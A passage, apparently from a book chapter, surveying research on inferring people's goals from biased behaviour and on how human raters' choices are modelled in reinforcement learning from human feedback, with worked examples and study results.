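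Computers may also have influenced which of the older ideas survived. Pittsburgh has far too many possible routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues needed an algorithm that could add them up without listing them. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) later extended this kind of inference to hundreds of millions of road states. A psychologically richer model that couldn't run on such a map would have been little use to these researchers. The need to run at this scale is a reasonable explanation of why simple formulas do well, but it doesn't mean the formulas describe people as computers.

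Lambert and colleagues warn that assumptions left over from earlier technologies can become blind spots. One such assumption comes from Thurstone, who worked with pencil and paper. To save himself arithmetic, he assumed that impressions of every specimen varied equally, though he knew the result was coarse. He could in principle have estimated how much the impressions of each one varied from comparisons between as few as four specimens. A computer can do that arithmetic in an instant, but a learner that uses a single β for all of a person's choices still makes the same simplification.

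## Inferring the goals of imperfect people from behaviour, 2015 to 2026

The taxi-driver model treated every departure from the best route as random, but people's mistakes often follow a pattern. Someone who gives in to temptation on Monday will probably give in on Tuesday too, and a learner that treats both lapses as random will eventually infer, wrongly, that they reflect a preference. In 2015 Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried to solve this problem by building some of these patterns into their model of the person.

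### Temptation and ignorance

Evans and colleagues kept the noisy-rational formula but allowed for two kinds of systematic mistake, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so a month in advance the person plans to wait for the $110, and then changes their mind when the thirtieth day comes.

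Some people foresee these changes of mind and others don't. Evans and colleagues illustrated the difference with Alice and Beth, who both prefer a vegetarian café to doughnuts. The shortest path to the café passes a doughnut shop, and another branch of the shop is slightly closer to where they start.

Suppose the café is worth 12, a doughnut is worth 6, and k is 1 per minute. The nearest doughnut is four minutes away, so at the start it is worth 6/5, or 1.2. The café is seven minutes away and worth 12/8, or 1.5, so Alice sets off for the café. Two minutes before she gets there, she passes the second doughnut shop. The doughnut is now worth 6 and the café only 12/3, or 4, so she stops for the doughnut. Beth knows she would do the same, so she takes a detour that reaches the café in eight minutes. At the start, the café is worth 12/9, or 1.33, by this route, which is still more than the nearest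 doughnut.

A person without these weaknesses would not have planned either walk, because Alice took a slow route to a doughnut and Beth took a slow route to the café. A noisy-rational learner can explain both walks only as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner considered the person's likes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness together. From Alice's walk, it inferred that she was either very erratic or easily tempted. If she was easily tempted, she had to like the café more than doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

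Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with ordinary people's judgments. They showed 120 people one of the two walks, along with earlier evidence that the walker liked the café. These people gave their highest ratings to explanations involving giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people, who saw no earlier evidence, more often thought that the walker was mistaken about which places were open or simply preferred one shop to another. The learner also ranked those explanations above temptation.

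People agreed less with the learner about the agent who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. Only 54% of 50 people agreed that this agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges is also a good test only if the judges are right, and Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as one of their priorities.

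Their learner could recognise only the weaknesses they had described to it, and they could hardly have described them all, since psychologists have described hundreds of biases and presumably missed others. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner can't work out the rest for itself, because watching a person isn't enough to determine both how the person plans and what the person wants.

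### Three explanations of a slice of cake

Their proof splits a model of a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. A planner and a reward function explain a policy if the planner produces that policy from that reward function.

Suppose Nadia eats a slice of cake whenever anyone offers her one. She may love cake and do what she wants. She may hate cake and be anti-rational, always doing what she wants least. Or she may have no preference and eat it out of habit.

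| Nadia is | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational cake lover | 1 | 0 | Do whatever has the highest reward |
| An anti-rational cake hater | −1 | 0 | Do whatever has the lowest reward |
| A creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Eat the cake, whatever the rewards are |

All three explanations predict with certainty that Nadia will eat the next slice, so even watching her eat a thousand more would not favour any of them over the others.

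In general, every reward function explains every policy under some planner. A planner is any rule that assigns a policy to each reward function. So for any policy we observe, there is a planner that assigns it to every reward function, as Nadia's habit does.

More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than the one Ng and Russell found, where many reward functions fit the behaviour of someone who acts optimally but a learner can narrow them down by watching the person in enough different environments.

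Asking Nadia doesn't help either, because speech is also behaviour. If she hates cake, wants people to know it, and always does the opposite of what she wants, she will say she loves cake.

An assistant that knows nothing about Nadia's planner can't rule out a large loss. Suppose getting what she wants is worth 1 to her and getting the opposite is worth −1. If the assistant always buys cake and she hates it, it gets −1 instead of 1, the worst possible loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average whether she loves cake or hates it, a loss of 1, which is still half the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem that for every policy an assistant could follow, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could.

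### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This principle, Occam's razor, would seem to count against a perfectly anti-rational cake hater. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then argued in three steps that the wrong explanations are among the simplest:

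1. A program that describes a planner and a reward function can be turned into a description of the policy with one more instruction, which is to run the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The three explanations of Nadia's behaviour take only a few instructions more than the policy. For example, a program can set the reward to 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and then choose the highest reward. So all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.
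3. A realistic explanation needs more detail. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can affect what people will pay for things, and they seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of each such effect.

The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, that individuals change their minds about it, and that no one has found a simple way to infer what people want from what they do, despite thousands of years of thought. These are good reasons to expect a realistic explanation to be complicated, but they don't prove that it is more complicated than Nadia's whole policy.

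Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. A learner could take the best explanation of Nadia's behaviour, however complicated, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before using them. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour, but in it Nadia wants to avoid everything she wanted in the original. It is also about as simple, since "choose the lowest" is as short an instruction as "choose the highest". The learner therefore can't use Occam's razor even to decide whether to give people what they want or the opposite.

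The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable", but this is a small weakness, because somebody would have to know the correct explanation already to design a language that favours it.

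### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People manage to understand each other anyway, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, assuming that people usually do something close to what they want makes it very unlikely that Nadia hates cake, and assuming that most people have some preferences about food makes it less likely that she eats it purely out of habit. Both assumptions are sensible, but a learner needs to have them before it sees her eat anything.

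They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is only partly right, because whether Nadia loves cake is a question of fact, even if her behaviour fits more than one answer. A detective also has to choose between stories that fit the same facts. But calling one of her choices a mistake requires a standard for how she should have chosen, and Hume's argument does apply to that standard.

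Some researchers explain biases as efficient shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power. A learner could use evolution as a standard by assuming that people's planning worked well in the conditions our ancestors lived in. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as what evolution selects for. A taste for sugar may have helped our ancestors survive, but that doesn't mean people eat cake because they want more descendants.

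The split between a planner and a reward function is itself a picture of the mind. It closely resembles a chess program, in which one part scores positions and another searches for moves. A programmer can replace either part without touching the other because somebody wrote them separately, but nobody designed Nadia's mind in separate parts. If she eats her aunt's cake because it would be rude to refuse, politeness may be one of her values, or it may be a habit that stops her from doing what she wants. She may not know which, and thinking about it could change the answer.

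Philosophers distinguished reason from desire long before there were computers, so this picture is not purely computational, and its resemblance to a program is no evidence that it is wrong. But the impossibility result is consistent with two views of people. One is that there is a true boundary between what Nadia wants and how she pursues it, which her behaviour doesn't reveal, and the other is that no such boundary exists. Armstrong and Mindermann write as though the first view is correct, and so do nearly all the researchers who have tried to get round their result.

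### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for the weakest assumptions that would let a learner discover a person's biases. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes impatience is the only bias might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

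They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone who always does the opposite of what they want also plans the same way every time. So they tried two further assumptions. One was that the learner already knows the person's rewards in some tasks, and can use those tasks to learn how the person plans. The other was that people are close to rational. In that case, the learner started with a neural network trained to plan like a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit what the person did.

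Shah and colleagues tested both learners on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around a small grid. Six kinds were rational, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or hyperbolic discounters like Alice and Beth, and the other six were the same but with added noise. The test was how much reward a system could collect for the person by acting on what the learner had inferred. The averages, as a share of the maximum, were:

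| What the learner did | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Studied tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started from a rational planner and adjusted it | 86.4% |
| Assumed that people are noisy-rational | 79.7% |
| Assumed that people are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Learned the planner with no starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only when the learner had help. The learner with no starting point did almost as badly as we would expect from the impossibility result.

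That learner was nevertheless the best at predicting what people would do. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grid, it predicted 72% of a rational person's moves, compared with 64% for the learner that started from a rational planner. It had found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour well, but the reward function was useless, so choosing between the learners by their predictions would have meant picking the wrong one.

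Shah and colleagues were disappointed by their results because neural networks plan imperfectly. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, a learner that used an exact planning algorithm collected 98% of the maximum reward, while learners that used neural networks to plan collected between 86% and 89%. They concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. That conclusion is too pessimistic, because the exact planner averaged only 72% across all 12 kinds of simulated people, brought down by scores as low as 9% when people were noisy. However, an exact planner that allowed for that much noise would be a fairer comparison, and might well have done better than the neural networks.

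They also admitted that their first assumption is strong. People have rules of thumb for particular tasks, so someone who plans badly when writing papers may plan very well when cooking dinner.

### What a mistake can reveal

Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan asked how much a learner loses when people are irrational. In *Human irrationality*, they started from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation to a perfectly rational planner, and changed one part of it at a time. This gave them eight biases:

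| Part of the equation | Simulated bias |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Picking with random noise |
| Probabilities of what happens next | Misjudging one's control over events; optimism or pessimism |
| Size of each reward | Reacting to losses and gains in a distorted way |
| Adding up rewards | Caring mainly about the most intense moment |
| Weight on later rewards | Three kinds of short-sightedness |

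The simulated people are rational planners with one faulty component, because each bias is a change to one part of the equation. This method neatly covers many biases, but it also determines which ones are included. For example, people often choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and no part of the equation obviously corresponds to that.

Chan and colleagues put them in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 actions and used Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each candidate. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores were better.

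A learner that ignores the evidence gives each candidate a probability of 1/64 and scores 4.16. A learner that becomes confident in a wrong answer can do worse. If it gives the correct candidate a probability of 1/1,000, it scores 6.9. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as noisy-rational could make a learner do worse than if it had learned nothing.

They also found, to their surprise, that a learner with the right model could learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. This was true of every bias except the distorted reaction to losses and gains. For example, if a perfectly patient person goes to the café, the learner can infer only that the café is worth more than 6 to them, the value of a doughnut. If the learner knows exactly how impatient Alice is, it can infer more from her walk. She set off for the café, so it must be worth more than 9.6 to her, or she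 would have chosen the nearest doughnut at the start. But she gave in on the way, so it must be worth less than 18.

A driving simulation gave a similar result. There were four candidate reward functions, so guessing would score 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars similarly under all four, and the learner scored 1.383. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged when speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake when it mattered a lot. The learner scored 0.690 from this driver, about the same as if it had narrowed the four candidates to two.

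*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reaches a related conclusion about people who, like the parents with the crackling baby monitor, repeatedly choose between two options and risk a different kind of mistake with each. The more uncertain the decisions are, the easier it is to learn how the person weighs the two mistakes. If every sound were obviously a cry or obviously a crackle, both parents would always get up at the right times, and an observer could not tell which of them worried more about missing a cry.

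Chan and colleagues compared rational people with the most informative version of each bias, so they showed that some amount of optimism or short-sightedness can make people's goals easier to infer, not that the usual human amount does. They also suggested that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task for a robot, but they had not tried it.

More practically, they found that a learner doesn't need a perfect model of a person's biases. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another was better than ignoring short-sightedness.

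### Options that nobody noticed

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two packets will infer that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

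If she had bought something that the robot's model treated as unavailable, the purchase would at least have shown that the model was wrong. Here there is no such warning, because she bought one of the two packets that the model treated as her options.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the options a person had and the options a robot assumed they had. In the worst kind, the robot wrongly assumed that the best option was available to the person, and the two sets of options also differed in other ways. The robot could then infer nearly the opposite of the person's true preferences, because the person seemed to have rejected the option they wanted most.

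Other mismatches did no harm on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from a short list as from a long one. Mistaking the short list for the long one then has the opposite effect on the robot's performance from the reverse mistake, and the effects are equal in size, so they cancel out if both mistakes are equally common. In real life they probably aren't, because a designer can easily list everything on a supermarket shelf but can't easily tell what a shopper overlooked.

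### How small errors grow

All of these learners had clearly wrong models of people, whereas Hong and colleagues' two theorems concern models that are almost right.

The discouraging theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. Suppose a heating dial runs from 0 to 1, and someone who likes the cold also has an odd fondness for a tiny range of settings at the very top. If the range is narrow enough, their overall behaviour is arbitrarily close to what a learner's model predicts for someone who likes the cold. But if the learner happens to see them set the dial to 1, it infers that they like heat. In the general theorem, the squared error in the inferred reward for some such person is more than half of the largest possible.

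Their other theorem puts a limit on the average error:

average of (θ′ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ is the number that determines the person's true reward function, θ′ is the learner's estimate of it, and D measures how much the person's behaviour differs from the model in the situations the person meets. Halving D halves the limit, so Hong and colleagues think human models are worth improving even if they will never be perfect.

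The limit depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere, so the curve can have only one peak, and c is the least amount by which it bends. The condition must hold for both the person and the model, and the theorem also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best.

The size of c matters a lot. Suppose θ is between 0 and 1 and D is 0.01. If c is 1, the average squared error is at most 0.02, or a typical error of about 0.14. If c is 0.01, the limit is 2, which is no help because the squared error can't be more than 1.

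Ordinary people can break the condition. Someone who doesn't care about fitness takes the lift, and someone who cares a bit takes the stairs, but someone who cares a great deal may take the lift to get to the gym sooner. The probability of taking the lift therefore falls and then rises as fitness matters more, so a learner that observes someone taking the lift could infer either that they don't care about fitness or that they care a great deal.

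Even where the condition holds, the theorem may guarantee very little. Hong and colleagues calculated how large D can be when a learner is wrong about a person's discount factor, the weight the person gives to later rewards. In their grid world, which had five actions and a top reward of 3, the limit is 500 for a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the true value is 0.97. The reward they wanted to infer was between 1 and 4, so this limit rules nothing out. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why small modelling errors did little harm in their tests.

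Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measured error. If cake is worth 0.01 to Nadia and the learner infers −0.01, the difference is tiny, but the learner has her preference backwards. If cake is worth 1 and the learner infers 100, the difference is large, but the learner correctly infers that she likes it. Their own measure is unaffected by overall scale or any other change that leaves the ranking of policies the same. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

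By this measure, Skalse and Abate found that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Their earlier work helps explain why. They proved that a learner with the wrong human model is guaranteed to get the ranking right only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for some other reward function that gives the same ranking. A wrong β meets this condition, but hardly any other mistake does.

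These results don't really contradict those of Hong and colleagues, who asked what happens on average with fairly well-behaved people and got a more encouraging answer. Skalse and Abate asked when a learner is certain to be nearly right, whatever the person's reward function is, and the answer is almost never. Good average performance is probably enough for a system that recommends films, but if the system runs someone's finances, that person would want to know about the exceptions.

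### People who are still finding out what they like

Most of these human models assume that the person already knows how to get what they want. Karim Abdel Sadek, Mark Bedaywi, Rhys Gould and Stuart Russell dropped this assumption in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). Their example is a viewer who watches several kinds of film before settling on thrillers, while a recommendation system tries to infer the viewer's tastes.

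They first assumed only that the viewer's choices improve, so that the average shortfall from the best choice eventually shrinks to zero. A system can then learn what the viewer likes most simply by predicting that the viewer's favourite is whatever they chose last. The system's total shortfall is then at most slightly larger than the viewer's own.

But the system can't infer anything else with certainty. Suppose a viewer watches only thrillers from the first day. The viewer may love thrillers and hate comedies, or may like all films equally. Watching only thrillers is a perfect choice under either preference, so no method can determine from this behaviour which one the viewer has. If the thrillers run out, the system can't determine whether to suggest a comedy or leave the viewer alone.

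The system can do better if the viewer is noisy-rational and learns what they like over time. Suppose β is 1 and a viewer who knows their own taste picks thrillers over comedies 80% of the time. The true difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or 1.39. For the first 20 films, the viewer doesn't know which kind they prefer and picks each half the time. After 100 films, they have watched about 74 thrillers and 26 comedies, and the system estimates the difference at 1.05. After 1,000 films, the estimate rises to 1.35 because the first 20 choices are a much smaller share of the total.

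This method requires a known β and a viewer who keeps choosing things they like less. As in Chan and colleagues' work, the viewer's imperfect choices reveal how much they like each option. The method also assumes that the viewer is discovering a taste they already had. Someone who grows to love documentaries by watching them may instead have acquired a new taste, in which case their early choices would be accurate evidence of what they used to like.

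### Simulated people and their known rewards

Researchers use simulated people in these experiments because, as Chan and colleagues explain, nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check a learner's answer. Asking people wouldn't settle it, since researchers would need to know how biases affect what people report, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

With a simulated person, the researcher writes the reward function, generates behaviour from it, and then tests whether the learner can recover it. Hong and colleagues used real people, ten players of a lunar-landing game, but the unknown "reward" was still the position of a landing pad that the researchers had placed. Although the players often crashed because they misjudged gravity, they were clearly trying to land on the pad.

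The true reward function was always one of Chan and colleagues' 64 candidates, so these experiments can measure the harm done by wrong numbers in a human model, as with the café-goer's habit, but not the harm done by a missing value, as with the promise to a friend. Skalse and Abate's theorems also assume that the true reward function is in the set the learner considers.

To simulate the café-goer who has promised to meet a friend, a researcher would have to leave the promise out of the learner's candidate reward functions. The learner would then give the true reward function a probability of zero, so its log loss would be infinite even if its best guess was sensible. The researcher could still measure how well the guess served the café-goer, but would have to specify how much keeping a promise is worth. If a person's values don't form a reward function at all, the researcher has no correct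 one to specify.

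## People as raters of AI answers, 2017 to 2026

Unlike researchers who experiment with simulated people, developers of language models have no correct answer for the learner to find. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they pay people to compare pairs of responses, train a neural network called a reward model to predict which response people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. RLHF's model of the human is an assumption about how a rater chooses between two responses.

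*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train large neural networks using people's preferences. The researchers wanted to teach game-playing programs and simulated robots tasks that people can recognise but can't demonstrate. Most people can recognise a good backflip, for example, but few could steer every joint of a robot through one.

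### How clicks become scores

Their method has four parts, which run at the same time:

1. The system acts in a game or simulation, and software picks pairs of clips from the recording, each one to two seconds long.
2. A contractor watches both clips and marks one as better, calls them equally good, or reports being unable to compare them.
3. The reward model gives every moment in a clip a score and adds up the scores. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between the two totals into a probability that the contractor prefers the first clip. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices more probable.
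4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the system to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour to compare.

Contractors typically took three to five seconds to rate a pair and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. They saw less than 1% of what the system did. On some tasks their ratings worked better than the game's own reward, perhaps because people give credit for partial progress.

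With a language model, raters compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips, and the reward model gives each answer a single score. If it scores answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 0.5, the formula gives a 62% chance that the rater will prefer A. If the rater picks B, training lowers A's score a little and raises B's. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

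The reward model assumes that every answer has one score, which is the same for all raters and doesn't change with their mood. It treats a rater's choice as depending only on the gap between two answers' scores, plus random error. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer blunt advice and 40% always prefer gentle advice. The reward model will give blunt advice a lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.4, just as it would if every rater slightly preferred blunt advice. A language model that learns to get the highest score will then be blunt with everyone, including the 40% who always prefer gentle advice.

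Christiano and colleagues threw away the pairs that contractors said they couldn't compare. That makes sense for clips of a robot falling over in two different ways. Throwing away a pair loses more when a rater can't decide between an honest answer and a kind one, because the difficulty is part of what the rater thinks.

Christiano and colleagues made one allowance for human error. In the plain formula, when two clips' scores differ by 10, a rater chooses the worse one only once in about 22,000 tries, but people make careless mistakes far more often. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, so the worse clip wins at least 5% of the time. Training minimises the log loss, the measure that Chan and colleagues used to score their learner. The assumption reduces the loss for a mistake at a gap of 10 from 10 to about 3, so one careless click can't distort the scores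 very much.

This is a sensible fix, but the extra error is still random. A rater who always prefers the longer answer, however bad it is, makes the same mistake every time, and the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher.

### Points collected and chances wasted

Adding up the scores in a clip also assumes that raters judge by what happens during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubted this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They compared two clips of a fast car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The car loses points for the scrape but none for the crash that hasn't happened yet, so a rater who only adds up points should prefer the clip where the car is about to crash.

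They proposed that people judge by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret = V(start) − [points collected + V(end)]

where V is the best total still available from a given position. Suppose each step costs a delivery van one point, and the van starts five steps from its destination, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination. It has collected −2 and V(end) is −3, so its regret is 0. In another it drives two steps the wrong way. It has again collected −2, but V(end) is now −7, so its regret is 4. A rater who adds up points is equally likely to prefer either clip, while a rater who judges by regret will prefer the first one 98% of the time.

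Knox and colleagues tested whether adding up points or regret better predicts people's preferences. They taught volunteers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with 50 points for arriving and a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep. Each volunteer then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each formula's predictions by average log loss, where lower is better. Adding up points scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

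The regret formula fits people's choices better than the points formula, but neither fits them well. Roughly speaking, the points formula gave people's actual choices a probability of 54% and the regret formula 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even so, with training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret formula led to near-perfect driving more often than the points formula. With 180 or more preferences, both formulas led to near-perfect driving. Knox and colleagues had also collected extra comparisons purely to help the points formula, which did worse than random driving without them.

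A more basic flaw in the points formula is that it can hide a mistake that changes the best plan. Suppose a learner mistakenly adds two points to every step, so that each step earns one point instead of losing one. The best plan is now to drive around forever and never arrive. But any two clips of the same length gain equally, so the formula predicts the same preferences as before, and no number of such comparisons would expose the mistake. The regret formula predicts different preferences for the two sets of rewards, because driving towards the destination is right under one and wrong under the other.

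As in the lunar-landing study, the researchers had set the rewards themselves, so the result can't show whether people's own values take the form of a reward function. The regret model also requires that raters can recognise the best move, which is harder in medicine than in a delivery game.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the difference between the formulas largely disappears when raters judge a chatbot's answers one at a time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) showed that the usual method of training language models follows from either formula. The difference matters again when people rate long tasks. An assistant that spends an hour trying to book a trip may do everything right and still find every seat sold. Someone rating the outcome would then disagree with someone rating the assistant's decisions.

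### What raters believe about the machine

A father whose daughter passed her driving test last week may tell her to avoid the motorway, and then take it himself. He wants a quick, safe journey for both of them, but he believes he drives better than she does. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's ratings of AI systems likewise depend on their beliefs about the systems' abilities.

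Participants were told that their ratings would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and safely overtaking. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, both cars drove legally along the same path, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously.

People who had seen the crash gave more cautious ratings than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. Dandekar and colleagues started with 259 people and kept 46 in each group after attention checks and balancing.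 They counted only answers that people were extremely sure of, so the result may not hold for hesitant raters.

People who saw the crash probably care about safety as much as anyone else but think this car needs a wider margin. A learner with the standard human model would instead infer that they care more about safety. Their ratings could also become outdated as the car improves, even though their values have stayed the same.

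Dandekar and colleagues also simulated raters who over- or underestimated a system that had to walk past a cliff. When half of the system's moves were random, it averaged −7.36 points with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who assumed perfect control. But when one move in ten was random, it did better with raters who wrongly assumed perfect control, scoring 3.11 points against 1.47 with raters who knew the true rate.

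Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the system does. This is good advice if the examples really are typical. But a company that hid the crashes could use the same technique to get bolder ratings, and the researchers warn that this would be manipulation.

### Answers without opinions

Learning from ratings assumes that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. The paper draws on survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Those people seem to have had no opinion, and answered to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant.

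The judge in Thurstone's model and a person without an opinion both give different answers on different days, but only the judge's impressions vary around a typical value. The formula fits both equally well. If raters split evenly between two answers, the reward model will score the answers as equally good, whether the raters carefully judged them equal or clicked without caring.

Other raters form a preference on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such preferences can still be useful. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to call that a weak preference for A. These preferences become a problem when the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which answer appeared first.

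Raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Asked which answer is more "helpful", one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for advice on what to do next. Each might give the same ratings a month later, so checking their consistency won't reveal the problem. A developer who mistakes this for a disagreement about values might build a separate reward model for each rater, when a clearer question would have been enough.

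Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two existing collections of ratings. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, so the 18.6% matters only to the extent that it exceeds that baseline. They also found that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction. This is a bigger problem for RLHF than the amount of inconsistency, because collecting more ratings averages out random errors but not a shared bias.

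They don't want to abandon RLHF, and they think raters have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They doubt that this holds for contested questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral, where a developer most needs to know what people value.

### Giving biased ratings less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the noisy-rational formula but give each rating its own β. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

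β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half and k sets how sharply it falls. Suppose θ is 0.5 and k is 10. A rating with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets a β of 0.05. If three raters make a biased choice and one doesn't, the three together start with a pull of about 0.14 on the scores and the one with 0.95. The lone rater wins.

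A single β for everyone can't do this. Lowering it makes all the raters look noisier, but the majority still wins.

Horter and colleagues tested the idea on questions with a known correct answer. One is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and often judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They generated ratings instead of collecting them from people, chose how often the biased answer won, and trained a language model on the result. The table shows how often the trained model gave the correct answer in the larger of their two datasets. Before training, the model did so 42.4% of the time.

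| Biased ratings for each correct one | Same β for every rating | β varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These improvements are large, but they depend on how often the language model detects the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias it detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time.

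A low β also misdescribes these raters because it implies that their choices are more random, whereas someone who falls for the Linda problem reliably chooses the wrong answer. In this method, β is a useful measure of how far to trust a rating, but it no longer describes how the person made the choice.

It is harder to decide what counts as a bias when there is no correct answer. A rater may prefer a reply that mentions a small risk of death, or one that supports keeping a failing family business. A language model could label the first preference as loss aversion and the second as the sunk cost fallacy, and both labels might be wrong. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they override people's judgments only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. However, the engineers and lawyers problem that Gigerenzer discussed also came from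 a famous experiment, and many participants may not have believed what the experimenters told them.

### Changing the rater to suit the formula

A developer can try to get ratings that fit the formula from the start, instead of correcting them afterwards. Besides the training described earlier, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried two simpler ways to do this. In one, they showed people each route's points or its regret. People's ratings moved towards the formula that matched the number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it.

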